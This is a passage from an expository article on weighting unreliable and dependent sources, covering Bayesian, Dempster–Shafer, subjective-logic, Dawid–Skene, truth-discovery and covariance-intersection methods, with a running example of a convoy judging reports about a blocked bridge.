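A simple program or a person would probably use the erroneous shortcut anyway, so Merdes and colleagues tested it by simulation. Each artificial agent received ten reports from one source and updated its belief in the claim. One group also updated its trust in the source, using a sequential version of the Bovens–Hartmann model. A second group did so using a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows for systematic liars as well as randomizers. A third group kept its trust fixed at about two-thirds. When the agents started with no information about the claim, all three groups were almost equally accurate by the Brier score. None of them learned to recognise a liar. An agent that begins by mildly trusting a liar believes the first lie, and each further lie then agrees with what the agent already believes, which raises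 its trust.

Olsson's agents dealt better with liars when they knew how often such claims are true, but they still made large errors. These results suggest that joint updating is a sound way to interpret a few reports from an unfamiliar source, but a poor substitute for checking a source's past reports against what happened.

### Dempster–Shafer theory and discounting

Bayes' rule requires a prior and an assumption about what an unreliable source would say. Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, can work without either. A source distributes a total of 1, called its mass, over sets of possible answers as well as single answers. Suppose a bridge is either blocked by a truck, blocked by debris, or open. A witness who heard only that "the bridge is blocked" puts mass on the set {truck, debris} without dividing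 it between the two. Mass on the set of all three possibilities is uncommitted, because it favours none of them.

Each claim then has a belief, which is the total mass that supports it, and a plausibility, which is the total mass that doesn't rule it out. Suppose a stranger who is truthful with probability 0.5 says "blocked", and nobody knows how the stranger behaves otherwise. The report puts a mass of 0.5 on "blocked" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted, so "blocked" has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1.

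Dempster's rule combines two independent sources in three steps:

1. Multiply each mass from one source by each mass from the other.
2. Assign each product to the answers that both sets have in common.
3. Discard the products for which there is no common answer (the conflict), and scale up the rest so that they add up to 1.

If two such strangers both say "blocked", the uncommitted share falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and "blocked" gets the remaining 0.75. If one says "blocked" and the other says "open", a quarter of the total is conflict. Discarding that quarter and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives "blocked", "open" and "uncommitted" a third each.

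Discounting accounts for doubt about a source before its evidence is combined with other evidence. *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* (2019) describes Shafer's version, in which the user multiplies all of a source's masses by its reliability α and assigns the remaining 1 − α to the whole set of possibilities. *Multidimensional Approach to Reliability Evaluation of Information Sources* applies this method to testimony about the type of weapon used in a bombing. If a source with a reliability of 0.8 says that the weapon belongs to some set of types, then 0.8 goes to that set and 0.2 to the set of all types. The 0.2 represents ignorance about the weapon type, not evidence that the source is wrong.

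The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two experts judge which of three explanations is correct. The first puts 0.99 on A and 0.01 on B, and the second puts 0.99 on C and 0.01 on B. These are the products:

| | Second expert: C (0.99) | Second expert: B (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **First expert: A (0.99)** | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
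| **First expert: B (0.01)** | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, supports B |

The rule discards 0.9999 of the total as conflict and scales the remaining 0.0001 up to 1. B, which both experts thought very unlikely, gets all the belief. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory, points out that the result is the same however small the masses on B are, provided they are above zero.

Discounting each expert by 10% changes the first expert's masses to 0.891 on A, 0.009 on B and 0.1 uncommitted, and the second's to 0.891 on C, 0.009 on B and 0.1 uncommitted. Multiplying the first expert's mass on A by the second's uncommitted mass gives A 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891, and C gets the same. B gets 0.0019, and 0.01 stays uncommitted. Dividing by the total of 0.19 gives A and C about 0.47 each, B 0.01 and the uncommitted share 0.05. This is much more sensible, since one of the experts is probably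 right and it isn't clear which. Even a 1% discount would leave B with less than 0.02.

Critics of Dempster's rule see discounting as a patch. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts it when there is prior information about the sources, but not when users apply it because the answer looks wrong. *DSmT* adds that conflict doesn't prove unreliability, since two competent professors can grade the same student differently. The critics' hybrid rule reassigns the conflict instead of discarding it, and in Zadeh's example it puts 0.98 on "A or C". *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion*, which retells the example with two witnesses to a murder, argues that the evidence should be added up in this situation instead of keeping only what the witnesses have in common. Its rule gives A and C 0.495 each.

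Bayes' rule would give the same answer, so the example is less damaging to Dempster's rule than it looks. The first expert puts exactly zero on C, and the second puts exactly zero on A. If both are right, only B is left, however improbable it seemed at first. The mistake is to accept a zero from a fallible source. A designer who discounts every source by its known error rate from the start never has to accept one, which answers the objection about repairs after the fact.

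### Subjective logic and chains of trust

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed subjective logic, a notation for trust. An opinion about a claim has four parts: belief *b*, disbelief *d*, uncertainty *u* and a base rate *a*, which is the probability of the claim before any evidence. The first three add up to 1. To get a single probability, the user multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief, giving *b* + *au*.

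*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) gives the usual way to convert a track record into an opinion. With *p* good outcomes and *n* bad ones, belief is *p* ÷ (*p* + *n* + 2), disbelief is *n* ÷ (*p* + *n* + 2), and uncertainty is 2 ÷ (*p* + *n* + 2). The truck driver with nine correct reports out of ten gets a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. A driver with 90 correct out of 100 gets 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. Both drivers were right 90% of the time, but the second has a lower uncertainty because there is more evidence for that figure, a difference that a letter grade doesn't show.

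Trust discounting adjusts an opinion as it passes along a chain of sources. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the rule: when B has an opinion about a claim, A multiplies B's belief and disbelief by A's belief in B, and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. If the driver is certain that the bridge is blocked and the agency's belief in the driver is 0.75, the agency arrives at a belief of 0.75 in the blockage and an uncertainty of 0.25. The convoy, whose belief in the agency is 0.80, arrives at a belief of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.40. Five links with a belief of 0.80 each would reduce the driver's certainty to a belief of only 0.33.

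The standard operator also turns distrust of a source into uncertainty, not disbelief in the claim. This is right for a careless source, whose report that the bridge is blocked is no evidence that it is open, but it discards what a known liar's report could reveal. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) discusses a simple alternative. Its defect is that it produces complete disbelief whenever a source is certain that a claim is false, no matter how little anyone trusts the source. *PaTAS* (2025) uses the standard operator to propagate trust through neural networks, with separate fusion operators for correlated and independent sources.

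The operator can give misleading results if a program applies it to raw reports. With a base rate of 0.10, the convoy's opinion converts to a probability of 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.64. If the whole chain is instead treated as a single Bovens–Hartmann source that is reliable with probability 0.60 and otherwise says "blocked" half the time, the probability of a blockage is 0.31. The results differ because trust discounting leaves trust in the source unchanged, whereas an unlikely report ought to reduce it. The higher figure would be reasonable if the driver had already taken the rarity of blockages into account and the convoy's trust applied to conclusions reached that way. A passer-by who sends a text message has probably not considered how rare blockages are.

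### Whether these systems add anything to Bayes' rule

Defenders of Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic argue that a single probability hides the difference between balanced evidence and no evidence. Haenni and Hartmann give the example of a coin drawn from a bag of three, two of which are fair and one of which has an unknown bias. In Dempster–Shafer theory, heads has a belief of 1/3 and a plausibility of 2/3, and the gap between them represents the uncertainty due to the unknown coin. A Bayesian would probably give heads a probability of 0.5, the same as for a coin known to be fair.

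The convoy faces this problem with a sensor whose failure modes nobody has studied. A Bayesian must still assume something about what the sensor outputs when it fails. In the stranger's case, the probability of a blockage was 0.25 if a random answerer says "blocked" half the time and 0.92 if they say it only one time in a hundred. If that rate is a guess, the calculated probability is less precise than it looks.

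A Bayesian can reply that probability theory already handles uncertain reliability. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gives each source's reliability a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. It starts with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, then updates the distribution using the source's record. For the driver with nine correct reports out of ten, the updated distribution has an average of 10/12, or 0.83. The subjective-logic opinion converts to the same 0.83 if its base rate is 0.5, because for a yes-or-no question the opinion and the distribution are the same thing in different notation.

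Applying the ordinary rules of probability to the distribution over the driver's accuracy also gives the correct weight to repeated reports. If the driver is equally accurate on blocked and open days, one "blocked" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.83 ÷ 0.17, or about 5. Two such reports from separate observations by the same driver have a combined ratio of about 18 rather than 25, because if the driver is less accurate than the record suggests, both reports are less reliable.

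The stronger Bayesian objection is about what a belief figure means. Haenni and Hartmann interpret belief as the probability that the evidence proves the claim, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. One "blocked" from a stranger who is truthful half the time gave a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1, but on a road where blockages are rare, the probability of a blockage can be below 0.5. If the convoy adds the prior of 0.10 as another source, Dempster's rule gives 0.18 for both belief and plausibility. Haenni and Hartmann show that their Dempster–Shafer models always give a single figure when the prior is precise, and that this figure is the Bayesian one when the source's error rates are known.

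The theory also makes assumptions about how the source fails. The figure of 0.18 is exactly what the Bovens–Hartmann formula gives if an unreliable stranger always says "blocked". Here, ignorance about the stranger's behaviour has the same effect as the most pessimistic assumption. A cautious user may want that result, but a Bayesian can get it too, and can report the full range from 0.18 upwards by trying every value of *a*.

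The Bayesian argument is stronger for the convoy because the base rate and the error rates are known. When they aren't known, masses and opinions are convenient for recording ignorance, as long as nobody acts on a belief figure as if it were a probability. They may also be easier to build into software that must handle conflict between sources when very little is known about those sources.

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, tried this with a language model that answers from retrieved documents. A smaller model scores how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer. A program then converts the scores into masses and combines them with a modified Dempster rule that moves 60% of any conflict to the uncommitted share. If that share is large, the system describes the disagreement or declines to answer. On questions with ambiguous evidence, 34.8% of its responses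 contained unsupported claims, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, a system that checks the quality of what it retrieves. EVIDENTIALRAG also acknowledged real disagreements more often (51.2% against 35.2%). On ordinary questions, the two systems were about equally accurate.

Some of the improvement may come from declining to answer more often. The new system declined 39.2% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 25.1% for Corrective RAG. A combined score for factual accuracy also rose, from 38.5 to 47.1, so declining more often probably doesn't explain the whole result. But none of the three rival systems was Bayesian, so the experiment doesn't show whether the masses themselves help. Testing that would require giving a Bayesian model with uncertain reliability the same scores and the same option to decline.

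## Learning how reliable sources are when the truth is unknown

Every formula for weighting a source needs an estimate of that source's error rates. These are easiest to estimate when the truth comes out later. For example, when a convoy reaches a bridge, its drivers can see which of that morning's reports about the bridge were right, and a program can track how often each source is right.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to keep such a score for online marketplaces. If a source has been right *r* times and wrong *s* times, then

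expected accuracy = (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

This beta rule, named after the probability distribution behind it, gave the truck driver 0.83 for nine correct reports out of ten. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each source's record, so a source with no record starts at 0.50.

Suppose one source has been right 3 times out of 3 and another 80 times out of 100. Their expected accuracies are almost the same (4/5 = 0.80 and 81/102 = 0.79), but the second estimate is much more certain. The 95% probability range for accuracy is 0.40 to 0.99 for the first source and 0.71 to 0.87 for the second. One mistake would lower the first source's expected accuracy to 0.67 and leave the second's at 0.79. The program should therefore store how many times each source has been right and wrong, not just the average.

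It should also keep separate counts for blocked and open days, because a likelihood ratio is calculated from two rates. After 100 checked days, the partner agency might have 8 detections on 10 blocked days and 9 false alarms on 90 open ones. The rule gives a detection rate of 9/12 = 0.75, a false-alarm rate of 10/92 = 0.11 and a likelihood ratio of 6.9, fairly close to the true 8. But the detection rate is estimated from only ten days, and its 95% range is 0.48 to 0.94. When the event is rare, even a long record can contain little evidence about the detection rate.

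Old results become less relevant as sources change. Jøsang and Ismail multiply both counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. Suppose the agency is right 50 times in a row, then replaces its local staff and is wrong 5 times in a row. Without forgetting, its expected accuracy is still 0.89. With a factor of 0.9, it falls to 0.57. But with this factor the record never amounts to more than about ten reports, so even a perfect source cannot score above 0.92.

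Other people's checks can add to a source's record, but those people may also be mistaken or dishonest. Jøsang and Ismail weight feedback by the reputation of the person who gives it. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) describes TRAVOS, a system that learns from repeated dealings which raters are reliable. Neither method fully protects against a source that builds a good record in order to deceive later.

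### The Dawid–Skene model

Often nobody finds out what was true. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, which contain measurement errors even when the correct entries are unknown. Its method estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together.

In their model, every question has a hidden true answer, and every source has a table, called a confusion matrix, that gives the probability of each report for each true answer. For yes/no questions, the table reduces to a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) uses this version to combine several programs that detect seizures in newborns. The model assumes that sources err independently once the true answer is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy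 Labels* (2024) explains that if the error rates were known, Bayes' rule would give the best answer.

Since neither the answers nor the rates are known, the program starts with a guess at the answers, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

1. **Maximisation:** Estimate each source's rates as if the current answers were correct. An answer with a probability of 0.33 counts as a third of a blockage and two-thirds of an open bridge.
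2. **Expectation:** Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer.

It stops when the numbers barely change. Dawid and Skene call this expectation-maximisation (EM) procedure "slow but sure". Here are the first two rounds for three sources that report on five bridges:

| Bridge | Source A | Source B | Source C | Majority | Probability of a blockage after round 1 | After round 2 |
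|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Blocked | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Blocked | Open | Blocked | Blocked | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Open | Open | Open | Open | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Open | Open | Open | Open | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | Blocked | Open | Open | Open | 0.33 | 0.53 |

According to the majority, two of the five bridges, 1 and 2, are blocked, a share of 0.40. Source A reported both blockages and raised a false alarm on one of the three open bridges, so its detection rate is 1.00 and its false-alarm rate is 0.33. B and C each reported one of the two blockages and raised no false alarms, so their rates are 0.50 and 0.

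For bridge 5, the program multiplies the share of bridges that are blocked, or open, by the probability of each report in that case. If the bridge is blocked, this gives 0.40 × 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.10. If it is open, it gives 0.60 × 0.33 × 1 × 1 = 0.20. The probability that the bridge is blocked is therefore 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.33.

In round 2, bridge 5 counts as a third of a blockage. The share of blocked bridges rises to 2.33 ÷ 5 = 0.47. A's false-alarm rate falls to 0.67 ÷ 2.67 = 0.25, and the detection rates of B and C fall to 1 ÷ 2.33 = 0.43. The two products are now 0.152 and 0.133, so the probability that bridge 5 is blocked rises to 0.53. The result now goes against the majority because B and C seem to miss many blockages, which makes their "open" reports weak evidence.

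Further rounds take the probability towards 1, which is far too confident for fifteen reports. Part of this false confidence comes from estimated rates of exactly 0 or 1. Adding imaginary observations, as in the beta rule, prevents such extreme estimates. The result also depends on letting the program estimate how common blockages are. If the convoy instead fixes that share at the known 0.10, the probability for bridge 5 settles at about 0.09.

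The starting guess also matters because every solution has a mirror image that fits the reports equally well, in which every answer is reversed and reliable sources become unreliable. Starting from the majority vote leads the program to the solution in which most sources are usually right. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from people's answers instead, which was sensible because it had only two language models to combine, and there is no majority when two sources disagree.

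### Truth-discovery methods

Truth discovery methods estimate answers and source reliability together, often for questions with more than two possible answers. Most start by weighting every source equally, then alternate between estimating the answers and estimating each source's reliability, as Dawid–Skene does. They differ mainly in how they measure error and what they assume causes it.

TruthFinder (2008) uses Bayesian reasoning in this loop and accounts for how similar the answers are. In an example from Li and colleagues' survey, a credible report that a patient is 175 cm tall also supports a report of 176 cm, but makes 185 cm less likely. TruthFinder assumes that sources work independently and that a given source is as likely to be right on one question as on any other.

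Optimisation-based methods choose the answers and source weights that minimise the total weighted disagreement between the answers and the sources' reports. *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014) presents one such method, called CRH. A source's weight in CRH is minus the logarithm of its share of the total error. If three sources account for 10%, 30% and 60% of the error, their weights are 2.3, 1.2 and 0.5, so the first can outvote the other two together. To widen the gaps between weights, CRH in practice divides each source's error by the largest source error instead of the total, which gives the worst source a weight of zero.

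CRH can combine different kinds of data, such as categories and measurements. In a small example, three databases list the city and height of five people. The first puts Joe in Washington, DC, and the other two put him in New York. CRH correctly selects Washington because it gives the first database more weight. The heights help determine the weights, and those in the third database are often far from the others, which lowers its weight. This works only if a source that is accurate about heights is also accurate about cities.

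Knowledge-Based Trust, a method from Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), separates a source's own errors from those of the software that reads it. They applied it at Google to 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from the web. The paper's example has eight pages and five extraction programs. Four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but misreadings produce twelve extractions for each answer. A method that treats each page-program pair as a separate source therefore produces a tie. If the pages are read correctly, each is 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong answers, the probability of "American" is 0.995.

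The convoy would need the same separation if a language model translated incoming text messages, because a bad translation would otherwise make the sender look less reliable. The method can separate the two kinds of error only if several programs read the same page, or one program reads many pages.

Learned reliability scores can provide information that popularity misses. Dong and colleagues checked 100 websites with trust scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score (Google's measure of how much other pages link to a site) above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

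Truth discovery is awkward to use in real time because every new report can change every grade. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore rejects it for a shared memory that must accept or refuse each AI agent's entry immediately. The convoy could instead recalculate the grades each night and use fixed weights during the day.

### When the majority is wrong

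A program that learns reliability from agreement can raise the weights of a majority that is wrong, which makes their next shared error even harder to overrule. Berti-Equille (2026) tested this in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* with 13 AI agents built on five language models. Six agents used the same weak model, Llama 3.2, and correctly answered 43–49% of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Four used versions of a stronger model, Qwen 2.5, and correctly answered 76–83%.

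The table shows each method's accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (which offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers), and ARC (a test of grade-school reasoning).

| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.847 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.500 | 0.551 | 0.840 |
| TruthFinder | 0.525 | 0.554 | 0.858 |
| CRH | 0.558 | 0.570 | 0.849 |
| About one vote per language model | 0.716 | 0.586 | 0.879 |
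| Best single agent, chosen with known answers | 0.823 | 0.801 | 0.905 |

On MMLU, Dawid–Skene chose the most common answer among the six Llama agents on 98.8% of questions, but that answer was right only 47% of the time. It also tended to rank less accurate agents higher, with a correlation of −0.62 between its ranking and their true accuracy. On 13 simulated sources that erred independently, the same program was right on 99.2% of questions, compared with 97.8% for majority vote. The agents' shared errors, more than the method itself, seem to have caused the failure on MMLU.

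Giving each language model about one vote, however many agents used it, helped on MMLU because the largest group of agents sharing a model was weak. In a repeat with 10,000 questions, the gain over majority vote shrank from 0.092 to 0.033. When Berti-Equille selected smaller sets of agents in which the largest group was the most accurate, this weighting usually reduced accuracy on MMLU. No statistic that Berti-Equille tried could distinguish the two situations without known answers.

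In other settings, learned weights can still help when many sources are bad. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) tested a language model that answered questions from several document collections, some of them adversarial. With one adversarial source, learned weights and majority vote were about equally accurate (0.738 and 0.744). With seven, learned weights scored 0.552 and majority vote 0.312. Weights based on the sources' true reliability scored only slightly higher than learned weights, at 0.555. This result may differ from Berti-Equille's because the bad sources gave wrong answers that varied, so the good sources still agreed with one another more often than the bad ones did.

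The most direct way to correct for a wrong majority is to include some questions whose answers are already known. The convoy could ask reporters about a bridge that one of its trucks has just crossed, without saying that it knows the answer. On twenty such questions, a source that is right 80% of the time would outscore one that is right 60% of the time about nine times in ten. In Berti-Equille's test, choosing the agent that did best on 20 questions with known answers gave an accuracy of 0.805 on MMLU, higher than any method of combining the agents.

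How a program uses the known answers matters. When Berti-Equille instead fixed between 1% and 20% of the answers inside the method that limits each model to about one vote, accuracy on the other questions changed by at most 0.02. Each known answer counted as one observation in an agent's record, the same as each of the many guesses. It seems better to grade sources on the known answers first and give the guesses less influence. But the convoy shouldn't simply keep its best source, because its sources may report on different bridges, while Berti-Equille's agents had all seen the same questions.

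Dong and colleagues had more success with known facts, probably because they had far more of them. They set the starting grades using facts from Freebase, a large public database, which reduced their measure of calibration error from 0.042 to 0.004. This probably overstates the improvement, because they also used Freebase to mark the results.

### New sources and new subjects

Most sources have short records. Dong and colleagues' programs found fewer than five facts on 74% of web addresses. Many questions also have few sources. *SmartMTD* (Fang, Sheng and colleagues, 2017) examined a dataset in which 55 sources gave author lists for one book, but two other books had only one source each. If a truth discovery program starts from the majority vote, a source that reports only on questions no other source covers always agrees with the majority, so it can look perfectly reliable without any evidence.

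Pooling the records of similar sources gives a better starting estimate of a new source's reliability. Suppose past checks show that members of the public detect 60% of blockages. The program can treat this as an imaginary record of 6 detections out of 10. A new reporter who detects two blockages out of two then gets (6 + 2) ÷ (10 + 2) = 0.67, instead of the 0.75 that the ordinary beta rule would give. After a hundred checked blockages, the reporter's own record would matter much more than the group's. The imaginary record should be larger when members of the group differ little from one another.

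Dong and colleagues merged pages that had too few facts with others from the same website. This halved the calibration error, from 0.042 to 0.021. But when they started from known facts, merging made the estimates slightly less accurate overall, perhaps because it hid real differences between pages.

A generous starting grade can reward people for abandoning a bad record. Jøsang and Ismail note that a dishonest seller can change names. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes Sporas, a system that starts every newcomer at the lowest possible reputation so that a new name brings no advantage. This would make the convoy discount useful evidence, because most public reporters are new and their reports have a likelihood ratio of 3. A reasonable compromise is to start newcomers at the average for first-time reporters, which already includes people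 who have returned under another name. The average would need frequent updating if the number of such people rose.

A program might also judge an unfamiliar source by its text. In a small experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a language model assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers. The model's score on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03 to 85.19, which is weak support for using such judgements in place of a source's track record.

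A source with a long record on one subject may have almost none on another. Suppose the truck driver has been right on 45 of 50 reports about roads and 2 of 5 about troop movements. A single grade would be 48/57 = 0.84, which is much too high for the driver's next report about troops. Separate grades would be 46/52 = 0.88 for roads and 3/7 = 0.43 for troops. Li and colleagues' survey describes methods that grade a website separately for each type of fact, as if it were several sources. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* also keeps trust strictly separate for each domain, partly to protect its reputation scores from attacks.

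Separate grades, however, each rest on less evidence. The driver's grade for troop movements depends on only five reports, so it could easily be wrong. The program can combine both remedies by starting each grade from the grade of similar sources on the same subject. Dong and colleagues use a similar hierarchy. They can merge a page's record on one type of fact first with the rest of the website's record on that type, and then with the website's whole record.

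### Reports that nobody checks

The convoy's decisions can determine which reports it checks. Over 1,000 days, the partner agency can be expected to report "open" on 830 days and "blocked" on 170. If the convoy drives to the bridge after every "open" and takes a detour after every "blocked", its drivers check only the "open" reports, of which 98% are right. They never find out that 90 of the "blocked" reports are false alarms. The agency's record looks excellent, and more data of the same kind won't correct that impression.

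Random audits can supply the missing data. Suppose the convoy sends a scout to the bridge on a randomly chosen tenth of the days the agency reports "blocked". The scout would make about 17 trips and find about 8 blockages and 9 false alarms. Each audited report stands for ten, so the program counts these as 80 and 90. On days without a "blocked" report, the drivers have found the bridge blocked 20 times and open 810 times. The program therefore estimates a detection rate of 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 90 ÷ 900 = 0.10, which are the agency's true rates. The real numbers would vary by chance, and the program must calculate the uncertainty in its estimates using the 17 checks actually made, not 170.

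The reports to check have to be chosen at random because those that are easy to check also tend to be easy to get right. A scout who goes out only in clear weather learns only how accurate the sources are in clear weather. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, an extension of Dawid–Skene that tries to correct for this by estimating how easy each question is. In GLAD, the probability of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*ab*)), where *a* is the source's ability and *b* is the question's easiness. A source with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time on a question with an easiness of 1, but only 60% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. The formula assumes that sources rank in the same order on easy and hard questions, so it can't replace checks in fog, where the order may be different.

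Selective checking also distorts comparisons between methods. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) used synthetic data to show that evaluating truth-discovery methods on a small set of known answers can bias the results. A method chosen because it did well on the nearest, busiest bridges may do worse than another on the remote ones, where the convoy has fewer reports and needs the method most.

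## Reports that share an origin

Three independent public reports of a blockage raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.75. One report and two copies of it raise the probability only to 0.25, because the copies would have arrived whether or not the first person was right.

Often the convoy can't tell whether a report is a repeat. Suppose there is an even chance that a second public reporter is repeating the first. If the bridge is blocked, the probability that the second person also says "blocked" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80. If the bridge is open, that probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.33 instead of 3, and it raises the probability of a blockage from 0.25 to 0.31. A report known to be independent would raise it to 0.50. The increase is less than half as large because a copy always agrees with the original, while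 independent reporters often disagree, so the agreement itself raises the probability of copying from 0.50 to 0.77.

### The effective number of sources

Sources can also be partly dependent without copying, for example if they all looked at the bridge through the same fog. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. If *k* sources are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then

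effective number of sources = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose ten people estimate the depth of the water over the bridge deck, each with a typical error of 10 cm (a variance of 100). The average of *k* such estimates has a variance of 100 × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] ÷ *k*. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), the variance is 10 and the typical error is 3.2 cm. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 55 and the typical error is 7.4 cm. Asking a thousand people would reduce that only to 7.1 cm, because averaging removes their individual errors but not the error they share.

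| Number of sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | None | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The upper limit is 1 ÷ ρ, so sources with a correlation of 0.5 are never worth more than two independent ones, however many there are. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low". A convoy with ten similar sources would gain more from adding one source that errs for different reasons than from adding ninety more of the same kind.

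The formula is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, but only approximate for yes/no reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for a case in which one source issues three yes/no reports, each right 65% of the time. If all three agree, they are worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6, whereas the formula gives 1.88 and 1.36. Most of the value beyond the first report comes from the second, which adds 0.53 of an independent report at a correlation of 0.3, while the third adds 0.18.

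A common shortcut is to count each source once. Shao and colleagues compared three simple rules with the exact Bayesian probability for two sources that each issue three reports. The table gives the average squared difference between each rule's probability and the exact one.

| Correlation within a source | Count all six reports | Count each source's earliest report | Count each source's majority answer once |
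|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the earliest report is worse than double counting when the dependence is weak. Using all three reports to work out the source's claim, then counting that claim once, is better than either alternative at 0.3 and 0.6. A program that deletes apparent duplicates as they arrive cannot do this.

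### Combining reports when the dependence is unknown

The formula is no help if nobody knows ρ. A partner agency's estimate may already include data from the convoy's own drone, for example, and the agency may not say so. Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, combines two numerical estimates safely in this situation. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the estimates, and let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be their covariance matrices, which record the uncertainty in each direction. The combined estimate *x* and its covariance *P* are

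*P*⁻¹ = ω*P*₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)*P*₂⁻¹

*x* = *P*[ω*P*₁⁻¹*x*₁ + (1 − ω)*P*₂⁻¹*x*₂]

The inverse *P*⁻¹ measures information, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose two drones estimate the position of a stalled truck. Drone A's estimate has a variance of 1 square metre from east to west and 9 from north to south, and drone B's has the reverse. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Convert each variance into information by dividing 1 by it. Drone A has 1 unit from east to west and 0.11 from north to south, and drone B has 0.11 and 1.
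2. Choose ω. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests the value that minimises the total variance, which is 0.5 here because the drones mirror each other.
3. Multiply drone A's information by ω and drone B's by 1 − ω, then add them. This gives 0.56 units in each direction.
4. Convert back to a variance, which is 1.8 in each direction.
5. Average the two positions, using the weighted information as weights. Drone A gets 90% of the weight from east to west and drone B gets 90% from north to south.

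The total variance falls from 10 for either drone alone to 3.6 for the two combined. Adding their information as if the drones were independent would give 1.8, which would be too low if the drones shared errors. Because the weights ω and 1 − ω add up to 1, combining an estimate with a copy of itself leaves both the estimate and its uncertainty unchanged.

*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains why covariance intersection never overstates the precision of the combined estimate, provided that neither drone's estimate overstates its own. Each drone's uncertainty can be drawn as an ellipse. Whatever the true correlation between the estimates, the ellipse for the best possible combination lies inside the overlap of the two drones' ellipses. Covariance intersection always produces an ellipse that contains this overlap, so it also contains the ellipse for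 the best possible combination.

Covariance intersection loses information. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates of a single quantity, each with a variance of 1. If they are independent, combining them properly halves the variance, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. Ten equally accurate, independent depth gauges would count for no more than one. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the results "pessimistic" because the method treats all data as totally correlated.

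Even a rough idea of what two sources have in common is worth recording, because it can recover some of the precision lost by treating all of their error as possibly shared. The split variant of covariance intersection separates the part of the error known to be independent from the part that may be shared. If each estimate has a variance of 1, half independent and half possibly shared, averaging the two reduces the independent half to 0.25 and leaves the other half at 0.5, so the combined variance is 0.75.

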